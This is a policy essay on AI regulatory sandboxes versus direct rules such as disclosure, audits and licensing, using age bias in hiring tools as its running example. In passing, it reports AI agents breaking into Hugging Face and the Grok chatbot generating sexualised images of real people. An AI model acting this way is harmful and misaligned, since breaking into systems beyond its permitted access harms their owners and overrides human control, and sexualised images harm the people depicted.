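The Cambridge Judge Business School report distinguishes product testing from policy testing. In a product test, a firm finds out whether its product works and whether people want it, and success means a launch. A policy test starts with a hypothesis about a rule, and success means that the regulator keeps, changes or abolishes the rule for a good reason. For the hiring tool, a policy test might ask whether requiring a person to review every low score keeps good candidates from being rejected. The regulator could require the review for a random half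 of the vacancies and compare the shortlists. Many sandboxes mix the two kinds of test, but a regulator that wants evidence for rules should write down the hypothesis before the trial begins.

Allen also doubts that AI is useful enough to justify relaxing rules for it. This argument is badly out of date, since one of her examples is a model that could not count the letters in "strawberry". Her objections to sandboxes as a way of learning do not depend on this doubt.

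### Volunteers and favourable conditions

The most important objection to sandbox evidence is that participants are not typical. Firms have little reason to apply if their products already comply with the law or if they claim the law doesn't cover them. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* cites critics who point out that small companies may also lack the legal staff to complete an application. The regulator then chooses among the applicants.

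Suppose 100 firms each make one hiring tool, and 20 of them apply to a sandbox, which admits them all. One of the 20 tools in the sandbox (5%) is harmful, as are 16 of the 80 outside it (20%). A regulator who generalized from the sandbox would estimate that 5% of all the tools are harmful, but the true rate is 17%.

| Group | Firms | Harmful products | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20 | 1 | 5% |
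| Other firms | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Whole market | 100 | 17 | 17% |

Testing the 20 products more thoroughly would not correct the error, because the missing information is about the other 80. If the regulator knows nothing about those 80, the overall share of harmful products could be anywhere from 1% (if none of them is harmful) to 81% (if all of them are).

Sandbox trials can also overstate harm, because firms may apply when a rule blocks an unusually risky product. If applicants made a fifth of all products, and 20% of their products were harmful compared with 5% of the rest, the harm rate in the sandbox would be 20%, while the rate across all products would be 8%. A regulator therefore can't assume that volunteers' products are safer and add a margin to the sandbox rate.

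How participants are selected matters much less when the question is whether something can happen. The UK's AI Airlock found, from only a few products, that medical software without adequate safeguards can operate outside its declared purpose. Estimating how common this is would have required a representative sample. Similarly, a sandbox can show that a requirement is unworkable for one honest, competent firm, which is a good reason to reconsider it.

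China offers evidence about selection on a much larger scale. Since the 1980s, its central government has tested many policies in a few places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) identified 633 such experiments in 19,812 government documents. The agency that coordinates many of the important experiments says that the sites should be fairly representative. But in 80.7% of experiments, the sites were richer on average than the places left out, compared with the roughly 50% expected from random selection.

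Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to political incentives. Local politicians with good prospects of promotion were more eager to take part, and personal connections influenced which sites ministers chose. Once an experiment began, local governments spent almost 5% more on the policy area being tested. This extra spending ended when the policy went national, so the results reflected conditions that the rest of the country would not have.

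These experiments tested public policies, and the officials had careers at stake, so the percentages don't apply to product trials, though the two mechanisms probably do. The FCA gives each sandbox participant its own case officer, and the company has good reason to assign its best engineers to the trial and answer every complaint within the hour, but a thousand later customers will not get that treatment.

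### Harms too rare to show up

A trial may also be too small to reveal a serious problem. If each use of a product causes a particular failure with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible after a trial with no failures. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

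The first phase of Utah's original Doctronic contract covered 250 patients. If all 250 cases were clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/250, or 1.2%, because a higher rate would produce 250 clean cases less than 5% of the time. A 1.2% failure rate would still affect 120 people a year at an employer that receives 10,000 applications annually.

| Trial with no observed failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
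|---|---|
| 250 cases, every failure noticed | 1.2% |
| 250 cases, half of failures noticed | 2.4% |
| 2,500 cases, every failure noticed | 0.12% |
| 30,000 cases, every failure noticed | 0.01% |

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which they often are not. Suppose the 250 applications come from five employers, and a fault in how an employer sets up the tool affects either all of its applicants or none. The regulator then has five independent cases, not 250. The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few cases, so the full formula is needed. It gives an upper limit of 45% for the share of all employers with a fault, even if none of the five has one.

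The World Bank reported in 2020 that no country had recorded a consumer complaint against a firm in a financial sandbox. Nobody can calculate an upper limit on the rate of harm from this without knowing how many customers took part, and some customers may have been harmed without noticing or complaining. Many regulators also limit the number of customers in a trial, which makes rare failures harder to find.

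Several countries could test more cases by trialling the same product and pooling their results. Ten trials of 250 cases each, with no failures, would reduce the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.12%, as long as they all tested the same version and counted failures the same way. The Global Financial Innovation Network, an international group of regulators, tried to arrange joint trials. It opened applications in October 2020 and required each firm to meet the entry criteria of every country where it wanted to operate. Allen reports that nine of the 38 applications passed and only two firms reached live testing. As of 2025 there had been no second round.

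Two tests add almost nothing to what one country could have learned alone. The EU's authorities should find cooperation easier because they all apply the AI Act and have common rules for admitting projects. They would still have to agree to share their results.

### Changed rules and better rules

Supporters most often cite Malaysia, which is a good example. Its law required companies to check new customers' identities in person, which seriously hindered online services, especially in rural areas. The central bank let WorldRemit, a British company that sends money abroad, check identities remotely under supervision. The Cambridge Judge Business School report says that customers liked the service and the central bank was satisfied with how it worked. The central bank then changed its rules to let such companies verify customers with selfies and other remote methods. It later tested similar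 technology with two fintech firms and seven banks, and published proposed requirements for electronic identity checks in December 2019.

The trial worked well because it tested one rule against one alternative. Whether the new rule is better depends on what happened to identity fraud afterwards, and a small trial is a poor guide to that. Criminals have much more reason to study a method once every company in the country has adopted it than when only a few hundred people use it. Job applicants likewise have more reason to tailor their applications to a hiring tool once it is widely used.

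Colombia gives sandbox graduates a two-year licence before its regulator decides whether to change the rules permanently. According to the World Bank, this process has led to new rules on cybersecurity, cloud computing and payments. But some policymakers told the World Bank that such changes came from open discussion between regulators and firms. If they are right, an advice office might have produced some of the same rules for less money.

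In Canada, a sandbox led to years of exceptions. Sarro (2025), in *Sandbox Fictions*, studied how Canadian securities regulators dealt with online platforms where people buy and store crypto assets. The regulators did reduce the most serious danger, that a platform's managers would steal or lose customers' money. Such failures had ruined customers of the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX in 2019 and FTX in 2022.

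The regulators did worse with less familiar dangers. They tended to act only when a risk resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or after the harm had become a public embarrassment. They also kept supervising platforms through individual waivers long after they had officially left the sandbox. When Sarro wrote, 19 platforms were operating this way, sometimes on different terms that nobody had publicly explained. In 2023 and 2024 the regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins (crypto assets designed to hold a steady value), although their public statements suggested the waivers did not allow it.

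Sarro's findings suggest that close contact with firms is not enough to make a regulator foresee new risks. But this is one case, and it doesn't show that regulators without a sandbox would have reacted sooner. The regulators had years of contact with these platforms, and much of what they learned went into private terms for individual companies, so a new competitor, or a customer comparing two platforms, could not easily tell what the rules were.

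The Chinese data show how biased trials can lead to poor national rules. Overall, 53.9% of the experiments became national policy, and those in unusually favourable places were much more likely to do so. Wang and Yang also found that national adoption was more likely when trial sites unexpectedly received extra income from land during an experiment, although this windfall had nothing to do with whether the policy worked. When these policies spread, places that resembled the original sites gained the most. The central government evidently did not allow enough for the conditions of the trial, despite decades of practice.

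### How a trial can encourage capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees or to share its outlook. It can involve corruption, but Allen is more concerned with cognitive capture, a subtle form in which officials who get most of their information from companies gradually adopt the companies' view of what matters.

A sandbox can lead regulators to see a product the way its maker does. The regulator chooses a firm and often announces the choice, which looks like a mistake if the product fails. The regulator's staff then spend months helping the firm, and they learn most of what they know about the product from the people who built it. If the technology is complicated, they may be unable to check what they hear. After five months with a hiring tool, for example, officials might be able to repeat the engineers' explanation for every strange score without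 having met a rejected applicant.

Allen says the regulator can become a "cheerleader" for the firm, a term she borrows from the law professor Deirdre Ahern. Allen adds that regulators who want their own participants to succeed may be reluctant to share bad news with colleagues in other countries or agencies. This would make it harder to pool the results that are most useful to share.

The idea of a sandbox may itself favour industry. A University of Oxford (2022) law faculty blog post about legal services identifies assumptions that sandboxes inherited from finance, including that innovation is almost always good and that customers will reject bad products. The second assumption fails for hiring tools because the customer is the employer, and a rejected applicant can't choose a different tool.

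Allen argues more from incentives than from measurements of how sandbox staff behave, and the examples are mixed. Sarro thinks the Canadian experience gives some support to the fear that sandboxes put innovators ahead of consumers. Utah's state office, however, acted unlike a captured regulator when it publicly criticised Doctronic's terms of service and wrote stricter contracts for later pilots.

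### Remedies

Regulators, including the FCA, have published their admission criteria. This makes favouritism easier to challenge, but the FCA does not name the firms it rejects, so outsiders can't check how it applies its criteria. The criteria also make the sample of products less typical, because a regulator that admits only products likely to benefit consumers will see fewer harmful ones. The regulator could offset this by reserving some places for ordinary products and publishing anonymous reasons for each rejection.

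Outside evaluation is less common. The two studies of the FCA's sandbox were independent, but the researchers had to match company names to commercial databases by hand, and they measured money because the databases recorded it. Utah has begun using outside evaluators for its healthcare pilots. To guard against capture, evaluators need the trial's raw records and the right to publish without the agency's approval. They should also hear from the people the product affects, such as rejected applicants, whose views neither the firm nor the agency is likely to collect.

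Firms in the FCA's sandbox submit a final report after about six months, as Cornelli and colleagues describe, and the EU's rules require the authority to write an exit report. A firm has reason to emphasise its successes in its own report, and an authority may do the same if it wants its sandbox to look useful. Both reports come too early to describe how the product performs once the special attention ends. Sarro recommends asking what procedures exist to monitor products after they leave, and the World Bank suggests surveying customers after the test. A second report a year later could cover both.

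The remaining remedy is to include firms that did not volunteer. China has tried something close to this: the central government assigned the sites in about 60% of its experiments. Overall, the sites were still richer than average, because the officials who assigned them had their own interests. Requiring firms to take part helps only if they are chosen at random or by a rule that officials can't bend.

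Even a small random sample would have exposed the error in the hiring example. Suppose the regulator tests 20 of the 80 products from firms that stayed away and finds four harmful ones. That suggests that about 20% of those firms' products are harmful, and 17% of products in the whole market. Twenty tests leave a wide margin of error, but they are enough to reject the sandbox's figure. If only 5% of the 80 products were harmful, there would be four, and a random sample of 20 would include all four only about three times in 1,000.

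The regulator could buy the products and test them without the firms' consent, but those tests would not let it observe recruiters using them. To find out how often people overrule a score, it would still need volunteers or a legal power to compel firms.

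## From observation to rules: triggers, deadlines and who decides

A trigger is a finding, threshold or date, set in advance, that obliges someone to decide on rules. Suppose a regulator tests a random sample of hiring tools, finds that a fifth of them mark down older candidates, and publishes the result. Unless the law requires more, the minister can promise to look at the result and then do nothing.

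*MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) argues that findings need an institutional route into guidance, supervision or rules. Legislatures have five common ways to build that route.

### Five devices compared

| Device | What the law requires | What happens if government then does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting date | A body reports its findings by a fixed day | Nothing changes |
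| Duty to respond | Government answers the findings, usually by a deadline | Nothing changes, but government has had to give an answer |
| Review clause | Someone reconsiders an existing law at set times | The law stays as it is |
| Sunset clause | The legislature renews the law by a fixed date or loses it | The law ends |
| Threshold fixed in advance | A rule applies once a measurement reaches a stated level | The rule applies |

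Legislators and journalists know when to start asking questions if a body has a reporting date, such as the 30 November deadline for Utah's AI office. But there is often no penalty for missing the date. The European Commission missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and the Act has no penalty for that.

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 adds a duty to respond. By 30 June each year, an independent committee reports on the country's progress in cutting emissions, and ministers must answer its points in Parliament by 15 October. They may reject every recommendation, but must do so in public. The duty fails when their answer is too vague to dispute.

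As passed in 2024, the EU's AI Act required the European Commission to consider every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses needed changing, and to report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission must propose amendments only "if necessary", and it decides whether they are. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, describe the Commission as the only body that can adapt the Act to new evidence. This is true of the detailed rules it makes under the Act, but amending the Act itself also takes the votes of the European Parliament and the member states. The AI Office, which gathers much of the evidence, is part of the Commission, so the Commission may have to handle findings that embarrass it.

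The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they share information about cyberattacks, expired under its sunset clause on 30 September 2025, amid a dispute over government funding. Congress revived it in November for less than three months. Neither the lapse nor the short extension depended on how well the law worked. A draft bill would extend it to 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

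Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the same draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, and that nobody had formally introduced it by early December. Companies that dislike having fifty sets of rules would have a reason to press Congress for a lasting national law before the sunset clause ended the ban.

A threshold fixed in advance leaves the least room for delay. In 1958 Congress added the Delaney clause to American food law, which bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. In 1977, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats fed large doses of saccharin, the FDA proposed a ban. Saccharin was the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and its users objected so strongly that Congress suspended the ban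 within months and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the tumours were caused by a mechanism that does not occur in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The clause was too crude because it did not allow for dose or for the differences between rats and people.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, an American writer on AI risk who has since joined Anthropic, set out a similar idea for AI companies in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under his proposal, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must delay development or release until certain protections are in place. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would need security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model, and safeguards that reliably stop users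 from getting such help.

Such a commitment, like the blueprint Bommasani and colleagues proposed, can win support from people who disagree about the risk, because sceptics expect it to be a very small burden. Karnofsky hoped that companies would work out the details voluntarily and that governments could later base regulation on the results.

A legislature can put both a threshold and the duty that follows into law in advance, so that the duty takes effect even if the legislature later does nothing. Opponents then need a majority to stop the rule, whereas normally its supporters would need one to introduce it. The legislature can still rewrite the law when it becomes expensive, as a company can with a voluntary commitment. The UK Parliament cannot bind its successors, and Congress overrode its own rule on saccharin. Setting the duty in advance therefore makes the promise harder to break,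 but does not fully solve the time-consistency problem that Koh and Sanguanmoo describe.

A law might require an independent audit of any hiring tool that shortlists older applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for equally qualified younger ones. (US officials have used this ratio since 1978 as a rough sign of race or sex discrimination.) If the test covers 500 applicants in each age group, a fair tool that shortlists 10% of each has about a 12% chance of triggering an audit by bad luck. With 5,000 in each group, it would almost never do so. The law therefore has to set the size of the test as well as the ratio. It also has to specify who runs the test, because a maker testing its own tool could pick the employers with the best results.

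Congress may be moving in this direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. A power to block is weaker than an if-then rule, because officials who see an alarming result could still decide not to block the model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a model would stay off the market if officials did nothing.

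### The UK since 2023

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper that left AI to the existing regulators. They would apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, without new law. A central team would monitor how well this worked and look for new risks. The government argued that regulators knew their sectors best and that hasty legislation could hold back innovation. It expected to introduce a legal duty later for regulators to consider the principles, but said it would not do so if monitoring showed the duty was unnecessary.

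In February 2024 the government accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, once people understood the risks better. Its policy was to observe first, but it did not say how much understanding would be enough to trigger legislation.

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that legislation would come within a year, but it didn't. MLex's *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* reports that the government's programme of May 2026 included powers for sandboxes but left the broader questions about AI regulation unresolved.

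#### The AI Growth Lab

Those powers were for the AI Growth Lab, a proposed sandbox for the whole economy. The technology department, DSIT, opened a call for evidence, *AI Growth Lab*, on 21 October 2025. Under the proposal, officials would relax particular rules for AI products that "current regulation hinders" and monitor the results. Successful pilots could lead to new guidance, codes of practice or statutes, according to techUK's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment*. The law firm Wiggin notes that the government did not intend to relax rules on some matters, including safety, fundamental rights and workers' protections. A hiring tool therefore probably could not get an exemption from age discrimination law.

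The government's main reason for the AI Growth Lab was competition. It saw British regulation as slow to adapt while the US, China and other countries were speeding up their pilots, and it wanted sandboxes "followed by the swift rollout of reforms", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Royal Statistical Society welcomed the Lab but warned, in *What the AI Growth Lab gets right*, that skills gaps and data that was not ready to use were bigger barriers to AI adoption than regulation was.

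In June 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the powers would come through a Regulating for Growth Bill and promised details "shortly", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An advisory version of the Lab opened that month, starting with legal services, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology news site. This version can explain rules to companies but cannot suspend them. The site also reported that the government aimed to legislate in the autumn.

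As designed, the Lab has a better process for turning evidence into reform than most of British AI policy. But firms apply to it, as they do in Utah, because a rule is in their way, so the process leads mainly to fewer or looser rules.

#### Parliament asks for a bill

Several parliamentary committees thought new rules were needed. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee said a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance exposed consumers to serious harm. The FCA, the financial regulator, had argued that its existing rules were flexible enough, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*. One of these, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers. The committee asked the FCA for detailed guidance by the end of the year.

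On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) went further and called for an AI bill with a single regulator, bans on some uses and prior approval for other dangerous ones. The committee's three main reasons were that British law applies mostly to people who use AI, not those who design it; that regulators cannot test a system before release or block it; and that the AI Security Institute has no statutory power and depends on developers' cooperation. The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), adds that powerful developers can pass liability on to their customers, so an employer might have to answer for age bias that only the maker of the hiring tool could have corrected.

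The government had two months to reply to the committee's 20 recommendations (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). This deadline is set by convention, not law, and a prompt reply can still contain little information. When another committee wrote to Narayan about AI regulation that month, Narayan (2026) replied within a week that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but gave no date for a decision and did not say what evidence would lead to one. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

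That other committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published its own report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of risk thresholds and of any power to halt a model's deployment. Without these, even a striking finding has no legal effect. For example, Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, reports the AI Security Institute's finding that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours, but no British law specifies what must follow from such a result.

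#### International principles first

The institute's warnings did produce a quick political response. On 29 November it warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though the institute was highly uncertain about this. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

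Burnham responded with four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026): human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Burnham wants other countries to agree to them in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that this agreement would come before any dedicated British AI law.

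The G20 presidency gives the government a rough timetable, but other countries can prevent an agreement. In September, Donald Trump told a United Nations meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, hours before Burnham proposed global principles there, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Britain had been hesitant too. Wingate (2026) reported that month in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control.

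On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained why the government was not legislating alone. He said that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed its own law, that no single country could pass such a law, and that testing before release should not become a legal duty. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain. According to Constantin, officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

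California, a single US state, has passed such a law, so the claim that no single country could do so is hard to accept. The fear of losing access to models is more reasonable. In 2024 Meta withheld some models from the EU and blamed European regulation. But most leading models are still on sale there. Britain could also begin with a duty to report incidents, which would give developers much less reason to leave than a licensing system.

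When companies give the institute access voluntarily, ministers may avoid making rules in order to protect that access. The companies then gain influence over the decisions that the institute's evidence is supposed to inform. A legal right of access would remove much of this influence, but ministers would have to risk a dispute with the companies to create it.

### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national plan for AI. Under Article 16, the government collects information about AI, investigates cases in which misuse has harmed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate, but the Act has no penalties for refusing. The law firm Hogan Lovells compares the Act with the British proposal in *AI Growth Lab* because both aim to support innovation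 as well as responsible AI.

The government has since put pressure on companies in at least two prominent cases. In October 2025 it asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright after people used its video generator, Sora 2, to make clips of characters resembling those in Japanese anime. The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, indicated that the government could use the new Act if OpenAI did not cooperate. In January 2026 the government asked X to stop the chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people, and opened an inquiry.

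Both companies changed their products, but these cases are weak evidence that advice without penalties works. OpenAI had already promised copyright owners more control, and X was under pressure from several governments. Japan's copyright and criminal laws also remained in force, so the companies still risked legal action. A small maker of hiring tools that gets no press coverage might respond differently to a request that carries no penalty.

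Buscemi and colleagues note that Japan's AI plan uses a repeating cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting. This gives officials regular chances to reconsider their policy. But Article 16 does not specify how many cases, or how serious a harm, would lead the government to propose binding rules.

### When observation becomes a substitute for rules

Critics suspect that some governments will never finish observing. Chris Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, complains in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* (2026) that governments since 2016 have repeatedly concluded that Britain needs no specific AI law. But observation can also show that no new rule is needed. The FCA may be right that its existing rules are enough, and the 2023 white paper openly allowed for that possibility.

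A long delay can be in good faith. Congress kept extending its suspension of the saccharin ban, and research eventually showed that it had been right to wait. But Congress had also ordered further study, required a warning label in the meantime and set dates on which the suspension would expire unless it voted again.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues defend some delay for a different reason. They argue that some legal uncertainty is useful because companies and authorities learn what a general requirement means by trying to apply it, and settling the details too early would cut this learning short. Their argument concerns the EU, where binding requirements already exist, so it supports leaving room for interpretation more than it supports having no law.

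A government's stated reasons for waiting are more revealing than how long it waits. In 2024 the British government said it did not yet understand the risks well enough, which research could change. By December 2026 its main argument was that a law might drive developers away. The AI Security Institute could double its output without answering that objection. If evidence about harm cannot change the decision, observation may have other uses, but it is no longer preparation for rules.

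How much weight a finding of no harm deserves also depends on how likely the observers were to notice harm. In the five-year example used earlier, the system had a 30% chance of being harmful. Suppose the observers find nothing wrong. That chance falls to about 4% if they would have caught nine in ten harmful systems, about 18% if they would have caught half, and only to about 28% if they would have caught one in ten.

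A government that has honestly concluded that it needs no rule should therefore be able to produce a record containing:

- the question and the finding that would have led to a rule, both written down before the observation began
- the date of the decision and the name of whoever made it
- an estimate of how much harm the observers could have missed
- the reasons for the decision, including the evidence against it
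- the new evidence that would reopen the question

The UK has published plenty of evidence since 2023, much of it from the AI Security Institute, but it has not said what finding would lead to a bill. The FCA could more easily explain what would lead it to write new rules. It could publish complaints and test results for AI products in finance, say how many of the problems its existing rules had corrected, and name the level of uncorrected harm at which it would act.

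A member of the House of Lords suggested in a June 2026 debate that a cross-party committee of both Houses take evidence on the proposals for an AI bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers would first have to put those proposals in writing. Witnesses could then give evidence for or against a particular duty, such as testing hiring tools for age bias, and a minister who dropped the duty would have to explain what was wrong with it.

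## How observing first compares with making rules directly

A legislature could pass several rules, such as a duty to test hiring tools for age bias, without waiting for a sandbox or a monitoring agency to report. These rules differ in how much the regulator has to know beforehand. An official who knows too little to ban a product may still know enough to require its maker to publish test results.

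### Five kinds of direct rule

| Rule | What the maker of a hiring tool must do | What the regulator must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Publish facts such as error rates for each age group | Which facts matter, and how to check them |
| Registration | Give government details of the tool and keep them up to date | Which systems to include |
| Mandatory audit | Have someone examine the tool against a stated measure | What to measure, and which auditors to trust |
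| Licence or approval | Get permission before selling the tool | What counts as safe or fair enough |
| Ban | Stop selling the tool | That the harm outweighs the benefits |

In 2023 the leading American proposals for regulating AI were disclosure, registration, licensing and audits. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues asked in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* whether regulators could make each of them work.

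Disclosure needs the least preparation. A law can require all "material" information and leave the firm to collect it. Disclosure also needs less political agreement. Lawmakers can make police forces reveal that they use face recognition without first agreeing that it does more harm than good, as they would for a ban.

Useful disclosure is harder to achieve. People must be able to understand the information and act on it, which rejected applicants usually can't. Someone must also check that information. American officials, for example, stopped testing random samples of food, and in 1994 Congress's auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 food labels would depend largely on the food industry.

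For registration, the regulator also has to decide which systems belong on the list. The US government struggled to do this even for its own AI. About 30 Stanford students spent more than a year compiling an inventory of federal uses. When a 2020 order then told agencies to publish their own lists, at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so. The border agency left out its face scanning because it did not consider it AI.

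A registration duty also needs enforcement. In a sample of American clinical trials, almost 55% broke the rules on reporting results to a federal database. Officials could have fined the sponsors thousands of dollars a day but avoided doing so.

Audits require an agreed measure, and a poor one can do harm. Guha and colleagues give the example of the four-fifths ratio, which companies often meet by removing any information closely linked to the protected group. That information may include the best predictor of job performance. The maker of the hiring tool could pass an age audit by having the tool ignore years of experience, which might leave older candidates worse off.

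A licence lets a firm carry on an activity, while an approval clears one product. Both require the regulator to set a standard before it has seen many products, and one standard is unlikely to suit every use of AI. The categories also overlap, because a disclosure duty so expensive that few firms can comply is effectively a licence or a ban.

Guha and colleagues warn against rushing into heavy regulation of AI as a whole. They recall that in 2010, when scientists announced a life form with a computer-designed genome, people feared home-made plagues that never came. But one false alarm is weak evidence that later alarms will be false, and the essay was finished long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

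### The argument over a licensing agency

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Microsoft also wanted licences for the data centres that run large models.

The case for such an agency is strongest where harm would be severe and permanent, as in a pandemic, because recalling the product would not undo the harm. A licence also gives a firm a reason to answer questions, since it won't get permission if it refuses to explain its tests. Under voluntary access, it could refuse and still sell its product. One agency could also make better use of scarce experts. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022, according to Guha and colleagues.

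The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, sets out the opposing case in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the knowledge needed to regulate it is already spread across dozens of agencies. Judging a policing tool has little in common with judging a music app. R Street says an agency covering every use would become a "shadow legislator". The agency could also end up serving the established firms that helped to write its first rules, because they would gain from raising their rivals' costs.

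The objection about expertise is convincing against a licence for every use of AI, including hiring, but weaker against a licence for a few very powerful models, where the danger comes from the model rather than the industry using it. The warning about capture applies to both kinds of licence. Altman's support for licensing is consistent with that warning, since OpenAI can afford to comply more easily than a start-up. But sandboxes carry a similar risk, so the warning is not a reason to prefer observing first.

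R Street also objects that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so an audit could be out of date before it was finished. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring approval only for important changes. Driverless car companies in California, for example, need a modified permit for seven kinds of change, including a change in the level of automation, as the law firm Covington explains in *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

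R Street wants policymakers to study each use of AI and fill any gaps through existing regulators instead of a new agency. This is close to observing first, but R Street also opposes compulsory audits and doubts that transparency rules work, so the study would depend largely on what firms chose to reveal.

### The approaches compared

In this table, observing first means that government imposes no new duties while it gathers evidence.

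| Criterion | Observing first | Disclosure or registration | Mandatory audit | Licence or approval | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm during the wait | Continues | Continues, but more visibly | Continues until someone acts on the results | Low if the standard is sound | Low if officials enforce it |
| Cost of a mistaken rule | None yet | Usually low | Moderate, including false reassurance | High: good products arrive late or never | Highest: all benefits lost |
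| Ease of correction | Falls as use spreads | High | Fairly high | Low once licence holders defend the system | Simple in law, but with little new evidence |
| Quality of information | Depends on access | Broad, but firms supply it | Detailed on the chosen measure | Detailed on applicants | Poor |
| Legal certainty | Low | High for the duty itself | Depends on the measure | Low before a decision, high after | High |
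| Democratic control | Lawmakers decide later, if at all | Voters can see what firms publish | Auditors may settle questions of value | Officials decide case by case | Lawmakers decide in public |

Observing first gives firms less legal certainty than its supporters often suggest. A firm that faces no rule today may spend years building a product that a later rule forbids. Even under a bad law, the firm knows what to expect as long as the law stays the same.

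Democratic control is the hardest criterion to score. Observing first leaves the decision to elected lawmakers, but vendors and buyers decide in the meantime. Licensing moves the decision to officials, who may have wide discretion. California's vehicle regulator can refuse a permit if a driverless car poses an "unreasonable risk", a term the regulations do not define. Audits can hide the decision altogether. Someone has to decide, for example, how much accuracy to give up for equal treatment, and Guha and colleagues warn policymakers against assuming that private bodies can settle such questions as neutral technical matters.

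### The EU AI Act: too early, or correctable?

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 would have regulated systems mainly by their intended purpose. It would have banned a few uses, set detailed requirements for high-risk ones such as hiring, and required little of the rest. This suited a hiring tool, which has one purpose, but not a model that can be used for many, such as writing poems and computer programs.

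Member states had begun to discuss this gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for foundation models. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by a threshold of 10^25 computing operations, must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

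The first draft was therefore written too early to address general-purpose models. But lawmakers corrected it before any firm had to comply, and they might have taken longer to act on ChatGPT if a bill had not already been in progress.

The second correction came closer to the deadline, in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties due to begin in August 2026. Under its proposal, the duties would begin within six or twelve months of a Commission decision that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas reports that the Parliament and the member states rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Firms can plan around fixed dates, but the standards may not be ready by then.

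The EU gave makers of hiring tools 16 more months to comply, but it published the change on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline. Firms that had prepared on time had already paid for work that slower competitors could put off. Even specialists have struggled to keep up with the change. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog complained in September that a surprising amount of current writing still treated the 2024 text as the law.

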